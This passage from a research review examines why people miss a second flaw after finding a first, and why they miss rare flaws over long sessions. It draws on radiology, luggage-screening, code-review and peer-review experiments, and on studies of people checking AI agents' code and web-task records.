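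The researchers repeated a shorter version with 18 radiologists at a congress in Vienna. The radiologists found 68.5% of the faint faces that appeared alone and 50.0% of those that appeared beside an obvious face. After correction, the expected rate was 66.3% and the observed rate was 47.4%. They stopped searching after 31.9 seconds when they missed a lone faint face, and after 21.2 seconds when they found the obvious face but missed the faint one. A programming error prevented the researchers from subtracting the time spent reporting the obvious face from the second figure, so the real gap in searching time was probably larger.

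The radiologists' loss looks bigger than the lay participants', but the sample was less than half the 40 people the researchers considered necessary, and each radiologist saw only six photographs with two faces. Time pressure may also have contributed, since the radiologists used an average of 26.9 of the 30 seconds available per photograph, compared with 18.6 for the lay group. The researchers did not publish their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand. The experiment shows that medical training doesn't protect people from stopping early in an unfamiliar task. But the radiologists were looking for faces in a forest, so it doesn't show how often they stop early with patients' scans.

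### Whether another flaw seems likely

Stopping sooner after a find can be a sensible response to the odds. In the forest experiment, each lay participant saw 36 photographs with an obvious face, 12 of which also contained a faint one, and 24 photographs without an obvious face, 12 of which contained a faint one. The chance of a faint face was therefore one in three for someone who had found an obvious face, and one in two for someone who had found nothing and was sure there was no obvious face. Participants did not know these proportions and received no feedback after the practice trials, so they could only have guessed at them. But a person with a rough sense of the odds would search longer when they had found nothing, without any feeling of "satisfaction".

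The psychologists Stothart and Brockmole tested the effect of such expectations more directly. After people had found a target, the researchers sometimes asked whether they expected another. Adamo and colleagues report that people who were less inclined to expect one spent less time searching after a find and missed more second targets. In the extreme case, people know that no targets are left. In *Component processes in free-viewing visual search*, participants knew that a display contained at most three targets, and they finished sooner when there were three because they could stop after finding the third.

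In ten experiments with untrained searchers, Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010) also identified expectations as an influence, along with time pressure, rewards and how often each kind of target appeared. Such results need careful interpretation, because changing what people expect can also change how well they find a single target. Two groups in the *Great expectations* experiment received slightly different instructions. They found both targets about equally often, in 56% and 53% of the displays that had two, yet the measured size of the subsequent search miss effect differed between them. Similarly, if a company told its reviewers to expect more flaws, its measured effect could change even if reviewers caught both flaws as often as before.

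### More of the same

The best evidence that finding one target directs people towards similar ones comes from a mobile phone game called Airport Scanner, in which players look at simulated X-rays of luggage and tap on forbidden items such as guns, explosives and large water bottles. Adamo and colleagues analysed experienced players' searches of about 127,000 bags that each held two forbidden items. Players were 19.2 percentage points less likely to find an item after finding a different one than when it was the only forbidden item in the bag, but only 6.5 points less likely after finding an identical one.

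The researchers did not correct for the order in which players found items, and this bias alone could produce a loss of 6.5 points. Players may therefore have been no worse at finding a second pistol than a lone one. But the bias should affect identical and different pairs about equally, so it does not readily explain the gap of almost 13 points between them.

Colour made a modest difference: the loss was 14.7 points when the items were the same colour and 17.4 when they were different colours. Similarity in meaning seemed to matter more. Among items of the same colour, the loss was 12.6 points if both were related to guns or both to explosives, and 18.8 if they were not. Players were also better at finding bullets after a gun than after an unrelated item of the same colour, although bullets and guns differ in size and shape. The game placed items at random, so a gun did not make bullets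 any more likely. In real luggage it might, in which case a screener who found a gun would have good reason to look for bullets.

Other experiments support the theory. *The Role of Working Memory in Dual-Target Visual Search* cites work in which the effect shrank as the two targets shared more features. But similarity can't be the whole explanation. Fleck and colleagues found subsequent misses even when both targets were equally pale letter Ts, and another laboratory experiment found no benefit from turning the two Ts the same way.

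The variety of targets may explain the difference. A person who searches for only two kinds of T throughout an experiment can easily remember both, but a player who might meet any of 79 forbidden items cannot keep them all in mind, so the latest find has more influence on what they look for next. Expertise may matter too, since in the simulated mammograms only the students did better when the second lesion was the same kind as the first.

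### The half-second after a find

Resource depletion is easiest to observe right after a find. Psychologists have long known of a brief lapse called the attentional blink. In the usual demonstration, letters or digits appear one at a time, about ten per second, and people often miss a target that appears 200 to 500 milliseconds after one they noticed. Adamo, Cain and Mitroff (2012), in *Self-Induced attentional blink*, tested whether the same lapse occurs when people search a still picture at their own pace.

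Researchers tracked the eyes of 28 people who were looking for a dark T and a pale T among L shapes. Participants found 85.1% of pale Ts that were alone and 69.5% after finding the dark one, though the order in which they found the Ts may exaggerate the difference. An attentional blink appeared in a separate analysis of cases in which their eyes landed on the pale T after leaving the dark one. Participants were less likely to recognise the pale T if they reached it 135 to 405 milliseconds later than if they reached it about a second later. They also did better within the first 135 milliseconds than in that middle interval, which is typical of an attentional blink.

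The lapse covers only one or two glances, since these participants moved to a new letter about every 270 milliseconds. So it can't explain why someone misses a face during nine more seconds of search, unless they keep looking back at what they found first. The researchers timed the lapse from the most recent look at the dark T, so each return to it could start another lapse.

Other experiments suggest that a first find can use up capacity for longer than that. According to Adamo and colleagues' review, crowding a lone target with other shapes did not affect whether people detected it, but crowding a second target made them miss it more often. A target that people can recognise with full attention may be too difficult when part of their attention is elsewhere. People also missed more second targets when there was movement in the display, and fewer when the first target disappeared after they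 found it. Stopping early does not readily explain the results for crowding or disappearing targets, because neither obviously changes a person's reasons to stop.

### From images to code

The explanations are compatible, since a reviewer may both stop a little early and see less while still looking. Which matters more seems to depend on the task. On a single chest X-ray, trained readers look at most of the places where disease is likely, and most of the lesions they miss after finding the first are ones they have looked at. Stopping early matters more when people can't easily tell whether they have finished, when another flaw seems unlikely, or when they must divide their time among many parts, as with a CT scan. Perceptual set should matter most when flaws come in many varieties. The attentional template theory could explain much of this, but no one has yet tested its main new prediction,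 that flaws unlike the first become less hard to find, relative to similar ones, as the search continues.

None of these experiments used text or code, so we can only infer what they imply for the invoice change. If early termination is the main problem, the position of the second flaw should matter. People can inspect an X-ray in any order, but they tend to read code from top to bottom, so a reviewer who loses interest after finding the bad name on line 8 would miss flaws below it, not above it. The effect should also be stronger for the record of an agent's full day of work than for a sixty-line change, because such a record, like a CT scan, has many parts and no obvious stopping point.

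Perceptual set would affect even a reviewer who read every line. Code, like luggage, can have many kinds of flaw, so one bad name could easily draw the reviewer's attention to other names. The same reviewer might catch the missing ownership check if the first flaw had been a missing login check, because both concern access to data. In the result with guns and bullets, a connection in meaning helped players even when the items looked different, which makes this plausible. Under the attentional template theory, the preoccupation with names should wear off, so the reviewer would be more likely to miss an access flaw on line 10 than one on line 41.

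The attentional blink is unlikely to matter much in code review, because it lasts only about half a second and a reviewer who stops to type a comment takes far longer. A more likely form of resource depletion is that the reviewer reaches line 41 while still wondering which other parts of the program call `getAllInvoices`. If so, misses should be most common where the code is hard to follow, just as crowding made second targets harder to find.

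Eye tracking would be less informative here than it was in radiology. A nodule is a visible spot, so researchers can measure how long someone looked at it. The flaw on line 41 is a missing check, and a reviewer can look straight at the line and understand what is written there without considering what it lacks.

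## Rare flaws and long sessions: misses that do not depend on a first find

A subsequent search miss arises within one item. Tiredness and the rarity of flaws could make a reviewer miss the ownership check whether or not line 8 had a bad name, and both depend on the whole series of items the reviewer works through.

People become less likely to detect flaws over a period of monitoring, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. People also miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The two are easy to confuse because people who look for rare things usually have to look for a long time.

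### Mackworth's clock

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to determine how long airborne radar operators should work before a break. Shalev describes the test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface, one step every second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, or once in every hundred movements, and they had to report each skip. Some participants watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

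After the first half-hour, participants missed many more skips, and they did no better later in the session. The break restored their performance completely. Performance also rose sharply when they received a telephone message an hour into a two-hour session encouraging them to try harder. Later experiments in three laboratories suggest that detection usually falls by roughly ten to twenty percentage points over a session, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research.

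Psychologists have disagreed since 1963 about whether people lose the ability to recognise the signal or become less willing to report it. For Mackworth's own clock, the evidence suggests that they become less willing. In 1968 Jane Mackworth compared that clock with one whose pointer moved smoothly and occasionally paused, and found that people lost ability only with the smooth one. By 1977 a survey of the field had concluded that people consistently become stricter about what they report, and that this often explains the whole decline.

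In contrast, a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found some loss of ability in the vast majority. But part of that loss may be an artefact. If people raise almost no false alarms to begin with, that number can't fall much further, so when they become stricter, only their hits drop, which looks like lost ability. In 2016 Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to report words for four-legged animals and mixing in names of other animals, which drew false alarms. On those words and the targets, people became stricter but no less able to tell the two apart. The dispute continues, partly because daydreaming is hard to rule out. Someone who is daydreaming reports nothing, which in the data looks like a mixture of stricter judgement and lost ability.

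The skips in Mackworth's clock test lasted only a moment, whereas line 41 stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline over time if signals stay visible. So the clock test is a better model of watching an agent's actions scroll past than of reading finished code. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents live. A tired code reviewer can still miss more flaws, but probably because they spend less time on each change.

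### Flaws that hardly ever appear

Rarity causes misses even when people can look for as long as they like. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked untrained people to find tools among overlapping objects in pictures made to look like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. (Wolfe's later summary says 2% of the pictures contained a tool, not 1%.) Experiments like this need very long sessions, here about 2,000 pictures when tools were rare, or people would see only a handful of tools.

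False alarms fell as misses rose, which suggests a criterion shift. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading theory that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they call something a target and give up sooner on a picture in which they have found nothing. A long run of clean items can therefore shorten a search, just as a first find can. An earlier meta-analysis by Horowitz attributed the effect to the criterion rather than to ability, though Wolfe calls the shift important but "not the whole story". Inattention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's thoughts drifted while they searched for rare or common targets, and concluded that mind wandering is the main reason people miss rare ones.

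*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) provides the best evidence from professionals. At a Boston hospital, 14 radiologists agreed to have 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, slipped into their normal work. These were spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20% vs. 27%), but that difference could be due to chance.

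The rarity of cancer was one difference between the clinic and the laboratory. Another was that the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the difference in misses, because the laboratory readers worked through all 100 cases in one sitting of about three hours, which should have made them miss more.

It is less clear how strongly rarity affects code reviewers, because the effect depends on what people learn about their mistakes. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on road hazards, blood cells and pairs of faces in which rarity made people miss more targets only when they were told after each decision whether they had been right. Without feedback, people in some classification tasks became more willing to report targets as they grew rarer, apparently because they began to doubt their idea of what a target was.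 Code reviewers soon hear from the author about a false alarm, but a missed flaw may not surface for months, if ever. This would probably make them stricter about what they report. Radiologists also get only partial feedback, and those in the Boston study still missed more cancers when cancer was rare.

Rarity may also explain part of the vigilance decrement. Craig analysed 30 published experiments in 1978 and found that people start a session by overestimating how common signals are and reporting too many. As they learn the true rate, they report fewer, so their hits and false alarms both fall. A reviewer who expects many flaws in an AI agent's code but sees twenty clean changes in a row could make the same adjustment without being tired.

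### After the agent visibly fails

In the forest photographs, finding one face led people to search less for another in the same picture. Finding a flaw may instead lead reviewers to search the next item more, because it reminds them that the AI makes mistakes. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues looked for this effect in 36 people supervising a coding agent (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026).

Each participant completed six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with a silent flaw that the automatic checks did not catch, and one with a flaw that made the checks fail and was explained in a comment. In one task with a silent flaw, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A participant could have exposed this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. The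 order of the three kinds of task varied between participants but was the same in both rounds for each participant.

Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent flaws when the visible failure came just before them, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The researchers suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful and a single success may undo this.

These counts need a lot of caution. The 11 tasks came from just six people, and if they had resolved one more flaw, a standard test on the counts would no longer have been significant. The 9% figure is also lower than the proposed explanation predicts. If a failure makes people careful for a while and the effect then wears off, their success rate should fall back to about 39%, the rate when the silent flaw came before the visible failure in the round. Chance or harder tasks probably contributed, since the success rate for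 individual silent flaws ranged from 8% to 75%. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for differences in difficulty, but such an adjustment is rough with so few tasks. Overall, participants resolved about 40% of silent flaws whether the flaws came before or after the visible failure. The researchers call the result suggestive.

The failed checks also showed participants the visible flaw, so they did not have to find it. The experiment therefore concerns what people do after seeing an agent fail, which may differ from what they do after catching a mistake themselves.

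The findings on confidence rest on more data. Participants left 43 silent flaws unresolved, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had resolved the flaw, so a company can't identify the reviews that need a second look by asking reviewers how sure they are. In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent flaw, participants went beyond the automatic checks, but often by rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own work.

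Neither rarity nor a long session explains these misses well. Flaws were common, appearing in two-thirds of the tasks. Participants also improved during the session, resolving 28% of silent flaws in the first round and 51% in the second. Between the rounds they saw how their first three solutions had done, which may have taught them what to look for. Mackworth also found that telling people how they were doing could reduce or prevent the decline.

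### A reviewer who marked less and less

Data from the review of AI-generated advertisements do show a decline, but they come from one person. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) asked reviewers to mark the scenes in 15-second video ads in which the product looked wrong, such as a suitcase with a wheel in the wrong place. One reviewer, R2, checked 60 ads without seeing any findings from the company's AI checkers. R2 marked 25% of the scenes in the first 20 ads, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20, while the median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.9 and then 1.5.

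The later ads do not seem to have been better. When reviewers had seen the same ads with the AI's findings on screen, the majority marked 56%, 54% and 62% of the scenes in the three groups. Rarity is also an unlikely cause, because product flaws were common in these ads. R2 may have become tired or bored, especially since they had already reviewed all 60 ads two weeks earlier.

But nobody established which scenes were wrong, so some of the decline may reflect fewer false alarms. The other reviewer who worked without AI findings, R1, also sped up, from 4.3 minutes per ad to 2.5, but marked 31%, 37% and 30% of scenes, so faster reviewing does not always mean fewer marks. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and added it after they had read the results. It shows that a reviewer's output can halve within 60 items, but not how often this happens.

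### Fewer flaws, and far fewer pairs

As AI systems improve, subsequent search misses should become a smaller part of the problem, while the low-prevalence effect should grow. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 code changes by an agent have an obvious flaw and 100 have a subtle one, and that the two occur independently. About 20 changes will then have both, so a fifth of the subtle flaws occur alongside an obvious one. If a better agent makes each kind of flaw ten times rarer, 20 of every 1,000 changes will have an obvious flaw and 10 a subtle one, but only about one change in 5,000 will have both. The share of subtle flaws that occur alongside an obvious one then falls to a fiftieth.

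The total number of missed flaws can still fall. If reviewers missed 12% of the 100 subtle flaws and 30% of the 10, the same rates as the Boston radiologists, the number missed would drop from 12 to 3. Reviewers would catch a smaller share of the flaws, so each hour of review would achieve less, but customers would be safer. This gain would disappear if the company used the better agent to produce forty times as much code, since reviewers would miss 120 subtle flaws.

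Flaws in real code are probably not independent, because an agent that misunderstands a request may make several related mistakes. Pairs of flaws would then become rare more slowly than in this calculation. Long records, such as those of a full day's work, could also still contain several flaws even when short changes almost always have none.

The rarity of each kind of flaw matters, as well as the overall rarity of flaws. The Airport Scanner game had 78 forbidden items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by about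 the same number of percentage points. If code review works similarly, a reviewer who sees bad names every day and a missing ownership check once a year would probably overlook the missing check, however many flaws of other kinds the code contained.

### Varying the two causes separately

The coding experiment and the advertisement study did not vary how often the AI was wrong, so they can't show how reviewers would respond to a more accurate one. An experiment could separate the effect of a first find from the effect of rarity by independently varying the number of flaws per item and the number of flawed items per session.

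Suppose reviewers check code changes in two kinds of session. In one, 60% of the changes are flawed, and in the other, 6%. In both, a third of the flawed changes have only an obvious flaw, a third have only a subtle one, and a third have both. The researchers record how often reviewers report the subtle flaw, regardless of which flaw they find first, which avoids the selection error described earlier. The invented hit rates below show what different causes would produce:

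| Cause of the misses | Frequent flaws, subtle one alone | Frequent flaws, beside an obvious one | Rare flaws, subtle one alone | Rare flaws, beside an obvious one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First find only | 60% | 45% | 60% | 45% |
| Rarity only | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Both, independently | 60% | 45% | 40% | 25% |
| Both, but a find restores alertness when flaws are rare | 60% | 45% | 40% | 50% |

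The last row describes a real possibility, because finding an obvious flaw is stronger evidence of a subtle one when flaws are rare. In both sessions, half of the changes with an obvious flaw also have a subtle one. Among changes without an obvious flaw, a third have a subtle one in the first session but only about 2% in the second. A reviewer who has seen dozens of clean changes and then finds a bad name has good reason to read the rest of that change more carefully than usual. Researchers could remove this clue by making the two flaws independent, but if each appeared in 4% of changes, only one change in 625 would contain both.

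The researchers would also measure the vigilance decrement by shuffling the changes, keeping the sessions equally long and comparing how well reviewers did on early and late changes. Reviewers would rate their confidence that each change was flawed, including the clean ones, to help the researchers distinguish a criterion shift from a loss of ability. The researchers would have to give the same feedback in both sessions, because feedback can determine whether rarity has any effect.

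The main obstacle is the amount of reviewer time needed. In a session of 200 changes with 6% flawed, a reviewer would see only four of each type of flawed change, and at three minutes per change the session would take ten hours. The researchers would need dozens of reviewers and would have to spread each session over several days.

Wolfe and colleagues came close to such a design in 2007, when they tried several ways of helping people find rare targets, including displays with more than one target. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that those displays did not help. The only remedy that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, though this also raised the number of false alarms.

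## Second flaws in code, papers and agents' work

All the matched-control experiments described so far used images. Finding one flaw could interfere more with the search for others in code review, because following a calculation from one function to another takes up more working memory than looking at a picture. It could also interfere less, because someone who reads from top to bottom always knows how much is left.

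### Two flaws in five files

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) came closest to testing this in code review, although they mainly studied whether reviewers find fewer flaws in files that appear later in a change. They asked 106 people, 72 of them software developers, to review a Java change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long. The first and last files each contained one flaw.

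One of these flaws, the "corner case", was in the code for customer discounts. According to the documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off, but the code gave the discount only to levels 3 and 4. The other, the "missing break", was in the code for shipping costs. Without a `break` statement after the line for the United Kingdom, the program went on to apply the rule for all other countries, which doubled the cost. Some participants saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the rest saw them the other way round. Nobody told them that the code contained flaws. The two files did not call each other, so finding one flaw gave no obvious clue to the other.

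The researchers counted a flaw as found if a participant left a comment near it that clearly described it:

| Version | Found neither | Corner case only | Missing break only | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner case in the first file | 13 | 19 | 9 | 15 | 56 |
| Missing break in the first file | 17 | 7 | 15 | 11 | 50 |
| All participants | 30 | 26 | 24 | 26 | 106 |

Of the 52 people who found the corner case, 26 (50%) also found the missing break. Of the 54 who did not find the corner case, 24 (44%) found the missing break. So people who had found one flaw were slightly more likely to find the other, the reverse of what a subsequent search miss would seem to predict.

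Fregnan and colleagues considered whether participants might stop after one flaw because they assumed it was the only one. They dismissed the idea after a chi-square test, a standard check for a link between two outcomes, gave p = 0.888. The usual form of the test gives about 0.57 for the totals in the table, so they may have set theirs up differently. Either way, the six-point difference could easily be chance. But the sample is also too small to rule out a real loss, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 25.

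The totals also combine participants who reached the corner case first with those who reached it last. Reviewers tend to start at the top of the file list, so they are more likely to find the flaw in the first file first. Of the participants who found that flaw, 43% (26 of 60) also found the one in the last file, compared with 35% (16 of 46) of those who missed it. This comparison is closer to the question than the totals are, and it still shows no drop in detection after a first find.

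### How good reviewers can hide a loss

The problem with both comparisons is that people who find one flaw are not a random sample of reviewers. Suppose half the reviewers find any given flaw 70% of the time and the other half find it 30% of the time. The better reviewers then make up 70% of those who find the first flaw and only 30% of those who miss it. Even if finding the first flaw has no effect on the search for the second, reviewers who found the first will catch the second 58% of the time, and those who missed the first will catch it 42% of the time.

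Suppose that finding the first flaw lowers any reviewer's chance of finding the second by eight points. The rate for those who find the first flaw then drops from 58% to 50%, while the rate for the others stays at 42%. These rates are close to the 50% and 44% in the experiment, so a real loss of eight points could produce figures that seem to show a small gain.

Effort has the same effect as skill. Participants' only reward was a five-dollar donation to charity, and anyone who skimmed the code would have tended to miss both flaws.

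Adjusting for the participants' experience would probably not solve the problem. In the researchers' statistical models, years of experience with programming, Java and code review did not predict who found either flaw. People who had reviewed code more often in the previous three months were less likely to find the missing break. Perhaps the participants differed less in ability than the example assumes, but years of experience may also be a poor measure of how carefully someone reads on a particular day.

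Matched controls would avoid the problem, but every version of this code contained both flaws. A better experiment would randomly assign each reviewer a version with both flaws, only the early one, only the late one, or neither. Random assignment would make the groups about equally skilled. The researchers would count every reviewer, including those who missed the early flaw, and use the version with no flaws to check for a criterion shift.

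The early flaw should be easy to notice, because only reviewers who find it can be affected by finding it. Barely more than half of Fregnan and colleagues' participants found the flaw in the first file. If those people became 15 percentage points less likely to find the late flaw, the drop across the whole group would be only about eight points, and researchers would need around 600 reviewers per version for an 80% chance of detecting it. If almost everyone notices the early flaw, as with the bad name in the invoice change, about 170 per version would be enough.

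Even that is a lot of reviewers for a task of this kind. Of the 372 people who opened Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, only 106 provided usable reviews. Fewer reviewers would be needed if each checked several changes, but after the first few they would expect planted flaws.

### Later files and tired readers

Reviewers can miss a flaw near the end of a change even if they have found nothing before it. The corner-case flaw was found by 61% of participants (34 of 56) when the discount file came first and by 36% (18 of 50) when it came last. Fregnan and colleagues report this as 64% lower odds, meaning that the ratio of finders to non-finders fell from 34:22 to 18:32, not that 64% fewer people found the flaw.

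Detection of the missing `break` fell less, from 52% in the first file to 43% in the last, and that drop could be chance (p = 0.346). The researchers suggest that the corner case takes more mental effort because a reviewer has to compare the code with its documentation, whereas a missing `break` is a familiar pattern. One participant who found it habitually looked for `break` statements after forgetting them in their own code. The explanation is plausible, but there are too few data to establish that position affected the two flaws differently.

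Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.58 minutes and the last for 6.09. They may have spent some of the extra time on the first file getting used to the task or writing comments. Still, a reviewer who spends less time on the last file is likely to find less in it.

A subsequent search miss could be one of those reasons. The first file always contained a flaw, so if finding it made people worse at finding the next one, they would miss more flaws in the last file, just as they would if their attention had faded. But when the corner case came last, only 29% of the people who had overlooked the earlier flaw, a missing break, found the corner case (7 of 24), compared with 42% of those who had found the missing break (11 of 26). Both rates are well below the 61% for the corner case in the first file. The people who overlooked the missing break were probably weaker or more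 hurried reviewers on average, which may explain why they did worst, but a first find cannot explain their misses.

When the researchers showed participants the flaws afterwards, 73% said that position had no influence on whether they found the corner case, and 76% said the same of the missing break.

Company records would be hard to interpret for the same reason. Fregnan and colleagues also collected 219,476 code changes from 138 Java projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. Human reviewers had commented on about 27,000 of these changes. Later files received fewer comments, even after the researchers allowed for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether a file contained tests. Reviewers would produce this pattern if their attention faded or if they sent a change back as soon as they found something serious.

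Counting comments also doesn't measure how many flaws got through. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) looked instead at whether programmers later had to change a file as part of a bug fix. Across 330,343 changes, this happened to 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% in thirtieth. The measure is crude because it flags more than half of all files. Only large changes have a thirtieth file, and large changes had more later bugs anyway, so position may account for only part of the difference. The effect on later bugs looks much smaller than the 25-point drop for the corner case, though the two figures measure different things.

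### Planted errors in scientific papers

Peer reviewers of scientific papers work much like code reviewers. They recommend whether a journal should publish a paper and list flaws to correct. Researchers have tested peer reviewers by planting several errors in one manuscript so they can count how many each reviewer reports.

In a 1998 experiment at a medical journal, Godlee and colleagues introduced eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial with 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Each reviewer was asked to assess three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors. They found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

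Low averages alone don't show that reviewers stop early, because the errors may have been hard to find. But the count stays near two or three however many errors there are, which suggests they might. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions another experiment, in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a report of a clinical trial. If 95% is an average, each reader found about two. Reviewers who stop after finding a couple of good reasons for doubt would produce such numbers. But the similarity may be a coincidence, because the experiments used different papers and small inconsistencies may be much harder to notice than major errors of method.

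The *BMJ* results are evidence that reviewers differ greatly. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of academic publishing, gives the standard deviation for the first paper as 1.9 errors. If all the reviewers had been equally good, and finding one error had not affected the chance of finding another, it would have been at most about 1.4. Some reviewers found many errors and others hardly any, so people who had found one error were more likely than others to find a second, as in the code experiment. If finding the first error made reviewers less likely to find another, the effect was too small to outweigh their differences in skill and effort.

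Reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than the others did. The most commonly reported error was biased randomisation, a fault in the way a trial assigns patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected each paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Finding a serious error is a reason to reject, so rejecters would report more errors even if each had stopped looking soon after deciding. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that people stop looking once they have grounds to reject.

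Researchers could separate these causes if they could make some reviewers more inclined to reject without changing anything else. Godlee and colleagues did something like this by accident when they hid the authors' names from randomly chosen reviewers, which halved the odds that a reviewer would recommend rejection. If deciding to reject made lists shorter, these reviewers should have reported more weaknesses than the rest, but they didn't. The two groups who didn't know the names averaged 1.7 and 2.1 weaknesses, while reviewers who knew them averaged 1.8 and 1.9.

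This is weak evidence, because the expected difference is very small. Suppose hiding the names halved the odds of rejection, lowering the rejection rate from 60% to 43%, and each decision to reject led the reviewer to report one fewer weakness. The average number of reported weaknesses would then change by less than 0.2, which is within the ordinary variation between the groups.

In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), two groups of trained reviewers found 3.14 and 2.96 major errors on average, compared with 2.13 for an untrained group. The trained groups also recommended rejection more often, at 92% and 84% compared with 76%. Recommending rejection therefore doesn't prevent people from reporting more errors, but these reviewers had just learned what to look for. Nobody knows how many errors they would have reported with the same training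 if they had been less ready to reject.

A larger problem is that reviewers may leave out errors they have noticed. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, described in an article how he sent a paper with eight planted errors to 300 reviewers, none of whom reported more than five. Greenhalgh and Wells responded in letters to *Times Higher Education*. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, had been one of the reviewers. She remembers telling the journal that the paper had fatal flaws and would probably never be publishable, listing three, and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list, which they never requested. She suspects that many other reviewers did the same.

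Three fatal flaws are enough for an editor to decide against publishing a paper, but the five errors Greenhalgh didn't report still counted as misses in the experiment. She may have seen some of them without mentioning them, and she may not have noticed others because she had stopped reading closely. Only the errors she didn't notice could be subsequent search misses, and even those would reflect a deliberate choice to stop reading closely. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to ask reviewers for a complete list of errors.

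Newer tests of this kind often use AI systems as the reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and found that the best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93. The seven that all of them missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. This isn't direct evidence about people, but it is a reason to include omissions, such as the missing ownership check, in any test of human reviewers.

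### One verdict on an agent's work

Researchers have only recently begun to study how well people check the records of AI agents. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser for its user and records its steps in text and screenshots.

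In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once and checked its work. One task was to calculate how much a family would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them worked out the correct answer.

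The same task had other problems that a careful reviewer might have raised. Three participants noticed that ticket prices varied from day to day. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, where the aquarium is, although residents pay a different price. Two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Nobody noticed both problems.

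This is not evidence of subsequent search misses, although it looks like a set of them. If three people out of 12 notice one problem and two notice another, the two groups will have no one in common more than half the time by chance alone. Also, no participant saw a record with one of the problems removed.

Some participants noticed a flaw and accepted it. In one task, the agent had to collect all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site. It returned five of the six to one participant, who noticed that one was missing but thought five were probably enough.

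The other two studies tested whether a better display would help people check a finished task. In one, participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. In the other study, a new display built around such a list hardly changed accuracy, which was 77% with the new display and 73% with the original. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the original.

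Neither study can reveal a subsequent search miss, because participants gave a single verdict on whether each answer was correct. One error is enough to answer "no", so a participant who found a second error would get the same score as one who never looked for it.

The participants' remarks suggest that finding a first flaw could either stop reviewers from looking further or prompt them to start. One said that after an early error they knew that "everything else is not reliable", and such a reviewer might reject the answer without reading on. Another said they read the summary first and opened the detailed record only if they saw signs of inaccuracy, so a first flaw would prompt this person to look further. Several others also checked the record only when something in the result looked wrong.

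Stopping at the first flaw does little harm if the later errors follow from it. If an agent picks the wrong museum at step 2, every price it looks up afterwards is wrong too, and it will have to redo those steps anyway. In the aquarium task, though, correcting the child's price would leave the assumption about residence in place, and the family would still get the wrong total. An X-ray has no such chain of steps, so we can learn little from the medical experiments about how reviewers tell whether one error caused another.

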